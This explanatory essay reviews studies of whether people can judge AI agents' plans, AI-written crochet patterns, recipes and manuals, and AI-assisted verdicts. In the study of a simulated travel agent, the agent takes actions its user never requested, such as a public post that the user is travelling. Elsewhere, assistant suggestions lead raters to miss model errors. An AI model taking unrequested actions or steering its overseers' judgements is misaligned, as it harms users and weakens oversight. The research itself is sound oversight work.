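The owner of an app can try it out before relying on it. Users may not be able to test an agent that runs errands in the same way, because paying a bill or booking a flight has effects outside the software that may be hard to undo. Some agents therefore show the user a plan first, or ask for approval before each action. The plan may read like instructions for a person, but the agent carries it out, so the user has to judge how the agent will act on it.

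### Six errands in two stages

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people online could judge an agent's plans for six everyday errands. The errands were simulated, so no real money moved. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long obsolete.

In the planning stage, the agent wrote a numbered plan with main steps (1, 2, 3) and details under each (2.1, 2.1.1). In the execution stage, it turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer with the amount filled in.

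The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could control only the agent's plan, one only its actions, one both, and one neither. People who controlled the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one main step into two. They could also open a list of the actions available to the agent. People who controlled the actions saw each one before it ran and could approve it, give feedback so that the agent tried again, or specify a different action.

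The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole errand with all the necessary details, 3 or 4 if it had missing details or a misleading step, 2 if it broke the format rules, and 1 if it left out part of the errand. They counted execution as correct if it achieved the right result, even with harmless extra actions such as another flight search.

The table's first column of numbers gives each plan's original score, followed by its average scores after editing by the plan-only group and by the group that controlled both stages. The other columns show how often execution was correct. People in a pilot study rated the first three errands as riskier than the last three.

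| Errand | Plan score | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 2.0 → 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Check and repay a credit card debt | 3.0 → 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 → 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5.0 → 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a return flight | 5.0 → 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
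| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 → 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 → 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages combine effects in opposite directions. Only people who could edit the plan completed the currency errand. On the Japan trip, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who controlled the agent's actions corrected this more often. On the alarm errand, the original plan was right, and editing it made success less likely. Whether user involvement helps therefore depends on whether the agent has made a mistake, which is what the user is trying to find out.

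Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who controlled actions changed at least one. But participants deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times, although the currency plan needed a step to be split. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Even a perfect judge of plans could not have predicted every result, because execution went wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan scored 5. In most of those cases, the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

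### Two currency trades in one step

In the currency errand, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. In shortened form, the agent's plan was:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy 10,000 euros and confirm the purchase.
   - 2.2 Sell 5,000 dollars and confirm the sale.

The plan includes both trades, with the right amounts and a check after each one. But when the agent carried it out without help, it logged in, bought the 10,000 euros and stopped. It had turned main step 2 into a single action, so it never made the second trade or ran the check that would have shown the trade was missing.

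A reader can't see the fault beforehand without knowing that each main step becomes exactly one action and that each trade needs its own action. The login and the two trades need three main steps, but the plan has only two. Starting a new main step at the sale of dollars fixes the plan. Knowing about currency markets doesn't help, so a professional trader could miss the fault too. The study's tutorial had explained the format, but the plan reads so naturally as two trades that people had little reason to count the steps.

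Users could not fix this errand while approving the agent's actions. The login and the purchase were both correct, and nothing on the screen showed that the sale was missing. Even a user who noticed could not add a step at that stage.

The television repair plan had the opposite fault, an extra final step of sending the user the reservation number. No available action matched this harmless-sounding step, and in the example that He and colleagues print, the agent submitted the repair request a second time. A participant could have found the fault by comparing the plan with the list of actions.

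### Trust in plausible plans

The abstract of *Plan-Then-Execute* says that users "can easily mistrust the LLM agents with plans that seem plausible". The results show that He and colleagues use "mistrust" to mean trusting wrongly, not its usual meaning of suspicion. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) repeats the wording as if users had doubted the agent, while *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) correctly describes the finding as misplaced trust.

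Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later answered a similar question about the execution. He and colleagues call trust in a plan calibrated if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less, and trust in the execution calibrated if the person trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. Despite the name, both measure the accuracy of participants' judgments rather than their calibration.

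Each cell below gives the share of people with calibrated trust, first in the plan and then in the execution. The execution figures exclude cases where editing lowered the plan's score.

| Errand | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 11% → 48% | 20% → 44% | 13% → 51% | 27% → 49% |
| Credit card debt | 21% → 78% | 11% → 83% | 20% → 71% | 17% → 80% |
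| Television repair | 10% → 51% | 3% → 41% | 10% → 60% | 7% → 47% |
| Alarms | 94% → 94% | 97% → 92% | 80% → 88% | 90% → 86% |
| Return flight | 87% → 89% | 84% → 92% | 90% → 96% | 82% → 94% |
| Trip to Japan | 81% → 37% | 81% → 38% | 85% → 28% | 75% → 42% |
| Average | 51% → 66% | 50% → 65% | 50% → 64% | 50% → 65% |

Three of the six original plans were good, so a person who trusted all of them would have scored 50%. Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit plans saw the same ones, so their false acceptance rate can be calculated. They trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the good ones. H and F are both about 0.13 and d' is zero, which means that, as a group, they showed no ability to tell flawed plans from good ones.

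One objection to the scoring is that a plan's score did not always match its outcome. The credit card plan lost marks for not looking up the full card number. According to an appendix, the agent could not complete the errand without it, yet the agent succeeded 78% of the time with no user involvement. People who trusted that plan had good reason to, but the scoring counts them as miscalibrated. It also counts trust in the Japan plan as calibrated, although the agent nearly always got the trip wrong. But regrouping the plans by whether they usually worked barely changes the result. The same two groups trusted about 88% of the plans that usually worked and 86% of those that usually failed.

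Seeing the execution helped users somewhat. In the group with no control, 11% had distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the result. The other 52% trusted the result even though one of the two trades was missing.

Involvement had no reliable effect on calibrated trust, except that people who could edit the alarm plan judged it less well. Involvement also made people less confident and increased their mental workload. The study can't show whether people judge risky errands differently, because all three high-risk errands had flawed plans and all three low-risk errands had good ones. Participants could earn only five pence for each good plan or correct result, and might read more carefully if their own savings were at stake.

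### Plans from a language model and from a solver

People did better in an experiment where they could trace every step of a plan themselves. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people judge plans for puzzles in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. GPT-4o wrote some of the plans, and half of those were wrong. The rest came from a formal solver, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves, and were all correct. Each person judged two plans in each of four conditions, and rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 before and after seeing further information or a revised plan.

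| Planner | Correct verdicts (out of 2) | Trust, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.76 | 5.68 → 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.97 → 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 | Not significantly different from the model alone |
| Language model with refinement | 1.38 | 4.12 → 4.45 |

A person who accepted every plan would score 2 for the solver and 1 for the model, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show that people judge a solver's plans more skilfully. The model's score of 1.52 is about halfway between accepting everything and judging perfectly. The gap was also not statistically significant.

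Participants trusted the solver more even before they learned whether a plan was right, although by the second puzzle they could draw on the first result. So they showed some ability to tell good plans from bad, unlike the people with the errands, probably because the puzzles gave them all the information they needed to check a plan. There were few rules, and participants could follow the robot from room to room and notice when it left a room it had never entered.

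Explanations significantly improved people's verdicts but not their trust. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and participants learned from each one whether the plan was right before giving their verdict. The result shows that people mostly use a correct answer when given one, but it does not show that a language model's own explanations would help.

In the refinement condition, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line on. Participants then judged the new plan. Trust was somewhat higher than with the model alone, and verdicts were somewhat worse, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected.

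### Studies from 2026

No study from 2026 repeats the errand experiment, but several test parts of it with newer agents, and people still wrongly trust work that looks plausible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

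In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the errand's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different errands, so the comparison is rough.

The third study used GPT-5 and added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record. People judged answers correctly 72.9% of the time with the record alone and 77.1% with the list added. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with or without the list, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right ones. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the record alone and 4.82 with the list.

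These people were still much better judges than those in the errand experiment. With the record alone, they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers and 2 of 24 right ones, which gives a d' of about 1.5. But they worked in technology, they judged finished answers rather than plans, and many used the browser to do the errand themselves, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

Technically skilled people don't always read plans carefully either. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners who use coding agents, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. One described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction recorded only deep in another team's documents. As with the currency trades, nothing in the plan indicated the fact a reader needed to spot the fault.

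People may also become less careful as they use an agent. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people's self-rated trust rose from 3.62 out of 7 before the task to 5.54 during it, and they checked intermediate results less in the second half of the session.

Prompting people to think about a plan has had unclear results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, showed 214 people plans for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted flaw. People who had to name an assumption behind the plan accepted the fewest flawed outputs. The difference was significant compared with people who had to consider what would happen if a step changed, but not compared with people who got no prompt. After adjustment for the task and for differences between people, the group that named assumptions had the lowest accuracy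 instead of the highest. The study is therefore weak support for such prompts.

Lay users seem to do better when they approve single actions described in plain language. Deciding whether an agent should buy a $25 lounge pass, for example, takes no knowledge of how the agent works. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a d' of about 1.8.

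Some approvals of unrequested actions were reasonable. Of the people who decided on each action separately, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on each action separately. The study can't show why, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random. Both groups reported a high sense of control.

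## Craft patterns, recipes and repair instructions followed by hand

An agent can finish a task incorrectly before its user notices. People who follow instructions by hand work slowly and see the result of each step, so they have more chances to catch a mistake in the instructions. But they also make their own mistakes, so when a toy comes out lopsided or a shelf doesn't fit, they can't easily tell whether the instructions or their own work caused the problem.

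### A crochet pattern that reads normally

Online shops sell crochet patterns as written instructions with a picture of the finished object. The buyer can tell from the picture whether a toy rabbit is appealing, but not whether the instructions would produce it. If AI made the picture, the rabbit may never have existed. Plagiarism Today's *The AI Invasion of Knitting and Crochet* reports that many AI-generated patterns on craft sites don't match their pictures or are physically impossible.

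Crochet uses a hook to pull yarn into loops called stitches. The crafter makes a flat circle by working outward in rounds, with each round worked into the stitches of the one before. A single crochet ("sc") makes one new stitch in one old stitch, and an increase ("inc") makes two new stitches in one old stitch. The following pattern is an invented example.

| Round | Instruction | Printed count | Actual count |
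|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 sc in a ring | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | inc in every stitch | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 sc, inc; repeat to the end | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 sc, inc; repeat to the end | 24 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 sc, inc; repeat to the end | 30 | 30, with 3 old stitches left over |

Round 4 is wrong, although every line looks like one from a real pattern and the printed counts rise by six. The instruction "1 sc, inc" uses two stitches from the previous round and makes three, so repeating it nine times across the 18 stitches of round 3 makes 27. It should have been "2 sc, inc", which gives 24. Round 5 uses stitches from round 4 in groups of four, and 27 doesn't divide by four.

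An experienced crafter would probably notice the fault while reading, because rounds 3 and 4 have the same instruction and a circle like this normally gets one more plain stitch between increases each round. A novice who counts after every round would find the fault at the end of round 4. One who trusts the printed count would reach the end of round 5 with three stitches left over, and one who never counts might discover the problem only when two parts of a toy don't fit together. Even then, Plagiarism Today warns, inexperienced crafters may assume they lack the skill.

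### Forty patterns crocheted by hand

In *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution*, Wardle (2026) tested 40 AI-written patterns by crocheting them, which took about 60 hours. Four models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Inkling) received photographs of ten simple flat objects, such as a circle and a hexagon. Each model described each object, answered planning questions and then wrote a pattern. Wardle followed the patterns as literally as possible and checked for eight types of error.

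Only four of the 40 patterns were free of errors, all by Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average pattern had 3.5 of the eight types of error. This standard is strict, since someone making a coaster may not mind an extra round, and the most common error, found in 33 patterns, was the wrong number of rows or rounds. But 23 patterns produced the wrong shape, and none of the four hexagon patterns produced a recognisably six-sided piece.

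A reader could have predicted some of these failures with arithmetic. To lie flat, a circle must gain about

2πH / W

stitches in each round, where H is the height of a stitch and W its width. If the two are equal, that is about six, as in the invented pattern. With too few new stitches the circle curls into a cup, and with too many it ruffles. Kimi K3 and Inkling stopped adding stitches after the second round, apart from a decorative edge in Inkling's version, although both had set out to make a flat circle. Kimi K3's second round also made only half as many stitches as it stated.

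Wardle found that errors in keeping track of the work were the hardest to detect on paper. Typically, a model wrote a wrong instruction, gave a plausible stitch count after it, and based the next row on that count, as in the invented example. A careful reader could spot other errors, such as instructions to repeat from a missing asterisk, which appeared in five of Inkling's patterns and two of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

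Sometimes the pattern made sense but was for the wrong object. Three models described a quarter circle as a square and wrote patterns for a square. Wardle counted 12 patterns of this general kind among the 36 with errors. Someone who read only the pattern would have found little wrong with it, and would have had to compare it with the photograph to notice the mistake.

The experiment measured the quality of the patterns, not people's ability to judge them. Wardle crocheted and scored everything alone, knowing which model had written each pattern. Each model had one attempt per object, with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so newer models or other settings might do better.

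Wardle also showed that sounding right is weak evidence that a pattern works. *CrochetBench* (2025), an automated test, scores generated patterns partly by how much wording they share with the human-written originals. When Wardle replaced every number in the originals with a random one, the ruined patterns still scored far higher than those of all ten models in the benchmark. A buyer who judges a pattern by its familiar phrases relies on much the same evidence.

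Earlier results look more encouraging. Smeyers (2025), in *Analysis and Visualization of AI-generated Amigurumi Crochet Patterns*, had DALL-E 3 draw stuffed animals, then asked GPT-4o and o1 to write patterns from the pictures. The main score measured whether a pattern included the parts and colours in the picture. For parts, GPT-4o averaged 0.88 out of 1 and o1 0.91. Smeyers crocheted a few of the animals, and they were largely recognisable, though the gecko was missing its toes and mouth.

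Both results can be true because a toy can be recognisable and still have several of the errors that Wardle counted. Smeyers also found structural flaws that the score did not reflect. In GPT-4o's pattern for an imaginary creature, the horns were unstuffed tubes, open at both ends, and the body finished with twice as many stitches as the tail, which would make them hard to join. A buyer who only checks that the pattern mentions horns, wings and a tail would miss these flaws.

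A program called CrochetPARADE can draw a 3D model of a crochet pattern before anyone makes it, but the pattern must be written in the program's own strict notation. Dias and Karim, in *Translation of User Crochet Patterns to CrochetPARADE syntax using Large Language Models*, trained small language models to translate ordinary patterns into this notation, and the best reached 74% accuracy. If the model on the screen looked wrong, the user would still have to work out whether the error was in the pattern or the translation. Wardle adds that even a correct drawing can look very different from the crocheted object.

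### Deceptive sellers and honest errors

A seller who invents an author and sells an untested pattern is deceiving the buyer. Someone who shares a chatbot's pattern and says where it came from is not misleading anyone, but may pass on the same wrong stitch count. The buyer needs different checks in the two cases.

404 Media reports that Karen Bovard-Sayre, who has published books on lace techniques, found 36 lace books that seemed to be AI-generated, many of them aimed at beginners. One printed book described itself as a "wonderful instructional video", which anyone could recognise as odd. Another, about bobbin lace, had crochet and machine-made lace on its cover, but a beginner may not know what bobbin lace looks like. Experienced lace makers also know most of the designers in their small field. When Mary Mangan, the librarian of a lace group, looked into one suspicious book, she found no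 other work by its author.

Plagiarism Today advises buyers to look for photographs of people with the finished object, read reviews, and prefer sellers who posted patterns before 2022. These checks can help people avoid fraud, but they test the seller more than the pattern. An honest designer with a long history can still publish a wrong count, and an AI-written pattern may work if somebody has made it and corrected it. Etsy, a large craft marketplace, allows AI-generated patterns if the seller discloses them, but buyers can't tell from the disclosure whether a pattern works.

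Most patterns cost well under $20, and Plagiarism Today expects few disappointed buyers to ask for their money back, so refund requests wouldn't show how many patterns fail. Neither article measures how often buyers are fooled.

### Recipes judged on paper

In most studies of AI-written recipes, people read a recipe and rate whether it makes sense. No published study seems to have had people predict how an AI recipe would turn out, then cook it and compare the result with their prediction. It is therefore unknown how often home cooks accept a recipe that will fail.

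A reader can check that every ingredient in a recipe appears in the method, that the steps are in a sensible order and that the dish suits a vegetarian guest. Wrong quantities are harder to spot. Suppose a bread recipe calls for 500 grams of flour and two tablespoons of salt, which is about 36 grams of salt when around 10 is usual. A baker would probably object, but someone who has never made bread might rate the recipe highly and notice the mistake only when they taste the bread.

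Even a baker can't be sure how a recipe will taste just by reading it, and a clear recipe can still produce something dull. Whether a cake is cooked after 30 minutes depends on the tin and the oven. Some defects are hard to see even after cooking, as when chicken looks done but isn't hot enough inside to be safe.

Cooking is an imperfect test too, because cooks correct recipes as they go. Someone who adds water to a dry dough may produce good bread from a bad recipe. In a fair test, people would first predict the result, then cooks would follow the recipe exactly and tasters would judge the food without knowing who wrote the recipe. If some of the recipes failed, the researchers could calculate H and F for the predictions.

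Instructions could also be tested by computer simulation. *SIMMER*, a 2026 benchmark, uses a model of the world to look for hidden failures in AI plans. Wardle cites it as evidence that cooking instructions can look convincing and then fail. Such a test can reveal faults in a plan, but not whether a home cook would have spotted them.

### AI-rewritten manuals for blind users

Repair and assembly instructions usually come in a manual, so the AI's task is to explain an existing procedure. Blind users especially need this help because manuals rely on diagrams. For *Lost in Instructions* (2026), Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues interviewed 15 blind people about such work and watched seven others assemble, operate and repair household products. The seven chose their own AI tools, mainly ChatGPT and two apps that describe photographs, Be My AI and Seeing AI. The researchers allowed them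 about four times as long as sighted people had needed.

| Task | Steps done correctly without human help |
|---|---|
| Assemble a desk organiser | 11% |
| Assemble a ring light | 48% |
| Set a lamp timer | 11% |
| Work out why the timer didn't turn on | 0% |
| Set an alarm clock | 0% |
| Work out why the alarm didn't ring | 0% |

Only one of the 42 attempts succeeded without help and within the time limit. In that attempt, a former carpenter assembled the ring light, which had five parts that were easy to tell apart by touch and a manual with one action per step. The carpenter also did three of the organiser's four steps correctly, but none of the steps for the timer or the clock. Experience with AI tools made no clear difference.

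The percentages look especially low because the researchers counted every step after the first error as wrong. The manuals for the timer and the clock also contained no troubleshooting advice, so the AI tools had nothing to rewrite for those two tasks. Their output could still have included a note that the advice was missing.

Much of the guidance was unusable without sight. When participants asked for cues they could feel, about 80% of the answers still relied on colours, part labels or figures in the manual. The tools also used different names for the same piece, first "a rectangular mesh", then "a shelf" and then "a black panel". Padma Reddy and colleagues found false statements in 64% of all the AI's answers. One described a slider that the alarm clock didn't have, and another told the user to listen for a click that never came.

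How participants discovered the AI's errors depended on the kind of error. When one asked how to join panels A and D and the AI explained how to secure panel F, the mismatch was obvious from the wording. Participants usually noticed such answers and asked again. An invented part caused much more trouble, because they had to search the product by touch and could never be sure they hadn't missed it. One interviewee who had searched for a button that didn't exist said, "you start doubting yourself instead of the instructions".

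Users noticed other errors only later. A person building a utility cart thought a part fitted, then felt that something was off and called a sighted volunteer, who said the assembly was wrong. The builder had to start again. Another person didn't realize they had missed an instruction to remove a strip of tape until the printer wouldn't start. The manual and the AI had both buried that instruction in a long passage.

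Participants also sent photographs to the AI and asked whether they had the right part. It often described the picture instead, for example as a person holding a timer. Only two of the 15 people interviewed deliberately compared several apps and acted only when the apps agreed.

When participants asked for help, the experimenter described how each part felt, gave one action at a time and said how to confirm that it had worked. Participants made nearly 80% fewer requests for clarification than with the AI's instructions. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the experimenter knew the products and could see what the participant was doing. But adding a cue such as "until you feel one click" to an instruction to turn the knob gives the person an expected result to check against.

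Padma Reddy and colleagues measured completion, accuracy and workload, and described how errors were found. They didn't calculate what share of the false instructions participants noticed. The completion rates don't apply to sighted people, because they could compare the AI's words with the diagrams.

### Pictures of the next step and its consequences

Two systems from autumn 2026 try to show people the expected result while they work. *Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset display that photographs the user's workspace and generates a picture of how it should look after the next step, followed by a video of the action. Someone making a drink, for example, sees their own glass and jug rather than someone else's.

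In the September study, 24 people made a strawberry matcha latte, shaped red-bean mochi (filled rice cakes), set a dinner table and arranged artificial flowers. Each person did two tasks with generated guidance and two with clips from YouTube tutorials. Two researchers scored the steps against a checklist without knowing which guidance the person had used. The average score was 92.8 out of 100 with generated guidance and 86.6 with the clips. The checklist covered what the researchers could observe, such as whether the mochi were round, so a high score didn't mean the food tasted good.

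People took 1.5 seconds to confirm a step they had just finished with generated guidance and 2.5 seconds with the clips. The picture may have made checking easier, or people may have checked less carefully. Wu and colleagues note that faster judgements weren't necessarily more accurate.

The researchers asked people afterwards whether any guidance had seemed incorrect, impossible, outdated or mismatched. People reported such guidance in 26 of 48 tasks with generated guidance and 21 of 48 with the video clips, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some people may have reported a clip only because the cook on screen used a different bowl. The researchers planted no errors, so these counts don't measure how well people detect wrong instructions.

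The output probably contained errors that participants could have missed. In an earlier check of the image and video models, Wu and colleagues found at least one problem in 67 of 86 pictures and 82 of 90 videos. Participants easily dismissed some faults, such as a cup with two handles, but others made them doubt their own work. One person went back over earlier steps when a rubber band suddenly appeared in the flower video. Another said that seeing their own materials made them think "this must be how it should be done", although familiar materials are not evidence that the action shown is correct.

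The table-setting task suggests how this could mislead a novice. Six of 12 people placed the dessert spoon and fork correctly with generated guidance, compared with ten of 12 with the clip. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and the study doesn't establish that faulty pictures caused the mistakes. But someone who doesn't know where a dessert spoon goes can't tell on their own that a picture puts it in the wrong place.

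The October system in *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a short "What if ...?" question with a generated picture of what could go wrong, such as the result of putting soda water in a cocktail shaker. It also compares alternative methods and gives an overview of the steps. Twenty-four people each did a digital painting, played part of a survival game and made a cocktail, using a different version of the guidance for each task: text, pictures and on-the-spot markers; the same with generated videos; or the full system.

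The full system helped with painting, but there were no significant differences for the game or the cocktail. In painting, people using it completed 82.7% of steps without a recorded error, compared with 47.1% for those who had neither videos nor previews. They also scored 75.2% on a quiz about the task, compared with 54.2% for those with videos but no previews, though this difference was no longer significant after correction for all nine comparisons across the tasks. Only eight people used each version for each task.

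*Foresee* also didn't measure whether participants noticed wrong instructions. It recorded execution, quiz scores, workload and preferences. Nobody drank the cocktails. In interviews, participants said false details in the videos hadn't stopped them from understanding the actions. One used common sense to interpret an unnatural way of opening a lid, and another trusted the system by default.

A pilot study with six people offers limited evidence of how users respond when they do notice bad guidance. The version tested had a button for help after a mistake, but its first suggestions were inappropriate, and three participants stopped using it.

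The "What if ...?" pictures warn people about departing from the instructions, so they help only if the instructions are right. Sun and colleagues' system used plans that people had reviewed. If a plan were wrong, the system might warn users against the correct action, and the study did not test whether they would notice.

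## Giving the judge an AI assistant

A person who can't judge an AI's output alone can ask another AI for help. Virk and Liu split an explanation into steps, and FlowCheck checks an app against its owner's stated requirements, but both leave the person to decide what is wrong. An AI assistant can suggest a verdict. This could let people supervise AI on work they couldn't check alone, provided the assistant helps them notice errors in the output.

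*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of assistant on 3,957 questions with known answers. The 416 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and made 35,613 judgements in total. Each question received nine judgements, three without help and three with each assistant.

### Eight sets of questions and two assistants

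The questions came from eight datasets. In the largest, people marked four proposed answers to a question about a culture as true or false. In others, they judged which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. The rest covered facts that people could look up, reasoning puzzles, and cases where the law or medicine may treat groups of people differently. Only some of these tasks resemble checking an AI's work, since the others just required people to find the right answer.

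One assistant, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply pick the first or most confident one.

The other, based on Gemini 3 Flash, split the task into parts. It filled in the parts it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the rest blank for the person to fill in. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review. On the culture questions, it answered 96% of the parts and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

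### Accuracy where the model is wrong

Shi and colleagues also had both models answer every question on their own. Let e be the share of questions a model gets wrong. Let q0 be people's accuracy on those questions, and q1 their accuracy on the questions the model gets right. As with Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, people's overall accuracy is the average of q0 and q1, weighted by how often the model is wrong or right.

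The product e × q0 is the share of all questions on which people are right and the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues call it the opportunity, because on these questions a person could correct the model. The table compares having each assistant with having no help, and bases e on the model behind that assistant. The rounded figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Measure | No help → three candidates (Sonnet) | No help → task in parts (Gemini) |
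|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model is wrong (q0) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the model is right (q1) | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| People right and model wrong, share of all questions | 12.7% → 7% | 13.2% → 8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Per 1,000 questions, people with the three candidates gained about 48 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost about 56 where it was wrong. With the task in parts, they gained about 73 and lost about 53. The three-candidate assistant removed over two-fifths of the cases in which people could have corrected the model, which overall accuracy alone does not show.

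The lost corrections matter because people and models make different mistakes. If someone could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided people, combining them would give the right answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tested many software rules for making that choice, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

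All of the table's figures for people are verdicts of three raters, decided by their most common answer. Voting tends to exaggerate whatever most people do. If each of three people independently has a chance p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the vote is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

which turns 75% into 84% but 35% into 28%. On the culture questions set aside for testing, unaided individuals were right 60.2% of the time and the votes 71.0%. A lay user at home has no committee, so the individual figure is the more relevant one. The main pattern holds for individuals too. With the candidates, their accuracy fell by 12.6 points where the model was wrong and rose by 10.7 where it was right, averaged equally over the eight datasets. With the task in parts, it fell by 10.8 and rose by 17.5.

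### How wrong suggestions won people over

Offering several candidates did little to protect people from the model's mistakes, even though the right answer was often among them. When the model's top choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the chatbot replies. They couldn't see which candidate was the model's top choice, so the wording of the answers and reasons probably persuaded them.

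In one deception question, a chatbot gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three unaided raters recognised this reply as deceptive. The assistant argued both that the reply was not deceptive, because the chatbot had truthfully said it didn't know, and that it was deceptive, because the earlier answer had implied a gender. Two of the three raters with this help judged the reply not deceptive.

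Splitting up a task can mislead raters in a different way. In one question, raters had to pick which of two replies a user had preferred, and all three unaided raters correctly chose the first. The assistant split this into two questions, which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and filled in the second reply as the answer to both. All three raters who had this help chose the second reply. The two questions looked like separate considerations, but both answers reflected the same model preference.

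### Recognising unsafe plans

The robot tasks are the most direct evidence on whether people can judge a procedure by reading it. When a dangerous task named its objects and actions explicitly, people judging without help were right 89.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with the three candidates and to 84.9% with the task in parts. On safe tasks, accuracy rose with both kinds of help.

Without help, people correctly judged 84.7% of the robot tasks set aside for testing, counting safe and unsafe tasks together. If about half of those tasks were safe, people must have allowed roughly 80% of the safe ones, so they did not reach 89.7% on the unsafe tasks by refusing everything. Together, these two rates give a d' of about 2.1, compared with zero for the people who judged He and colleagues' errand plans.

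This is good evidence that lay people can judge procedures from text. But these procedures were short, mostly eight steps or fewer, and the danger was usually clear from the wording. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the tasks, gives the example "Break the Vase", with a plan to find the vase and break it. Anyone can see what is wrong with that plan without knowing how the robot works, whereas finding the fault in the currency errand required knowing how the agent worked.

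Participants in the two studies also judged different things. A person can tell that breaking a vase is a bad idea without knowing whether the robot would manage to do it. It is harder to judge whether a plan will achieve its goal, because the reader has to predict what will happen at every step. The robot result is therefore weak evidence about crochet patterns or travel bookings, where the usual fault is that the instructions don't produce what they should.

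People were also more cautious than Sonnet. They refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet would have allowed, and allowed only two that Sonnet would have refused. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, allowing 15 that people refused.

The drop with help is less certain than the high unaided figure. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, compared with 21 who had the candidates and 43 who had the task split into parts. Each unaided person therefore made about 175 judgements, nearly four times as many as each person in the group of 43, and may have improved with practice. Some of the official answers are also debatable. For example, one task asked the robot to slice a potato "without guidance", and the official answer was to refuse.

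### Where help added knowledge

Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the questions about treating groups differently. These questions follow a framework from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that fairness sometimes requires distinguishing between groups. For instance, a system that ignores sex would be wrong about the US military draft, which applies only to men. Shi and colleagues wrote their questions from legislation and medical sources, which few lay people know well.

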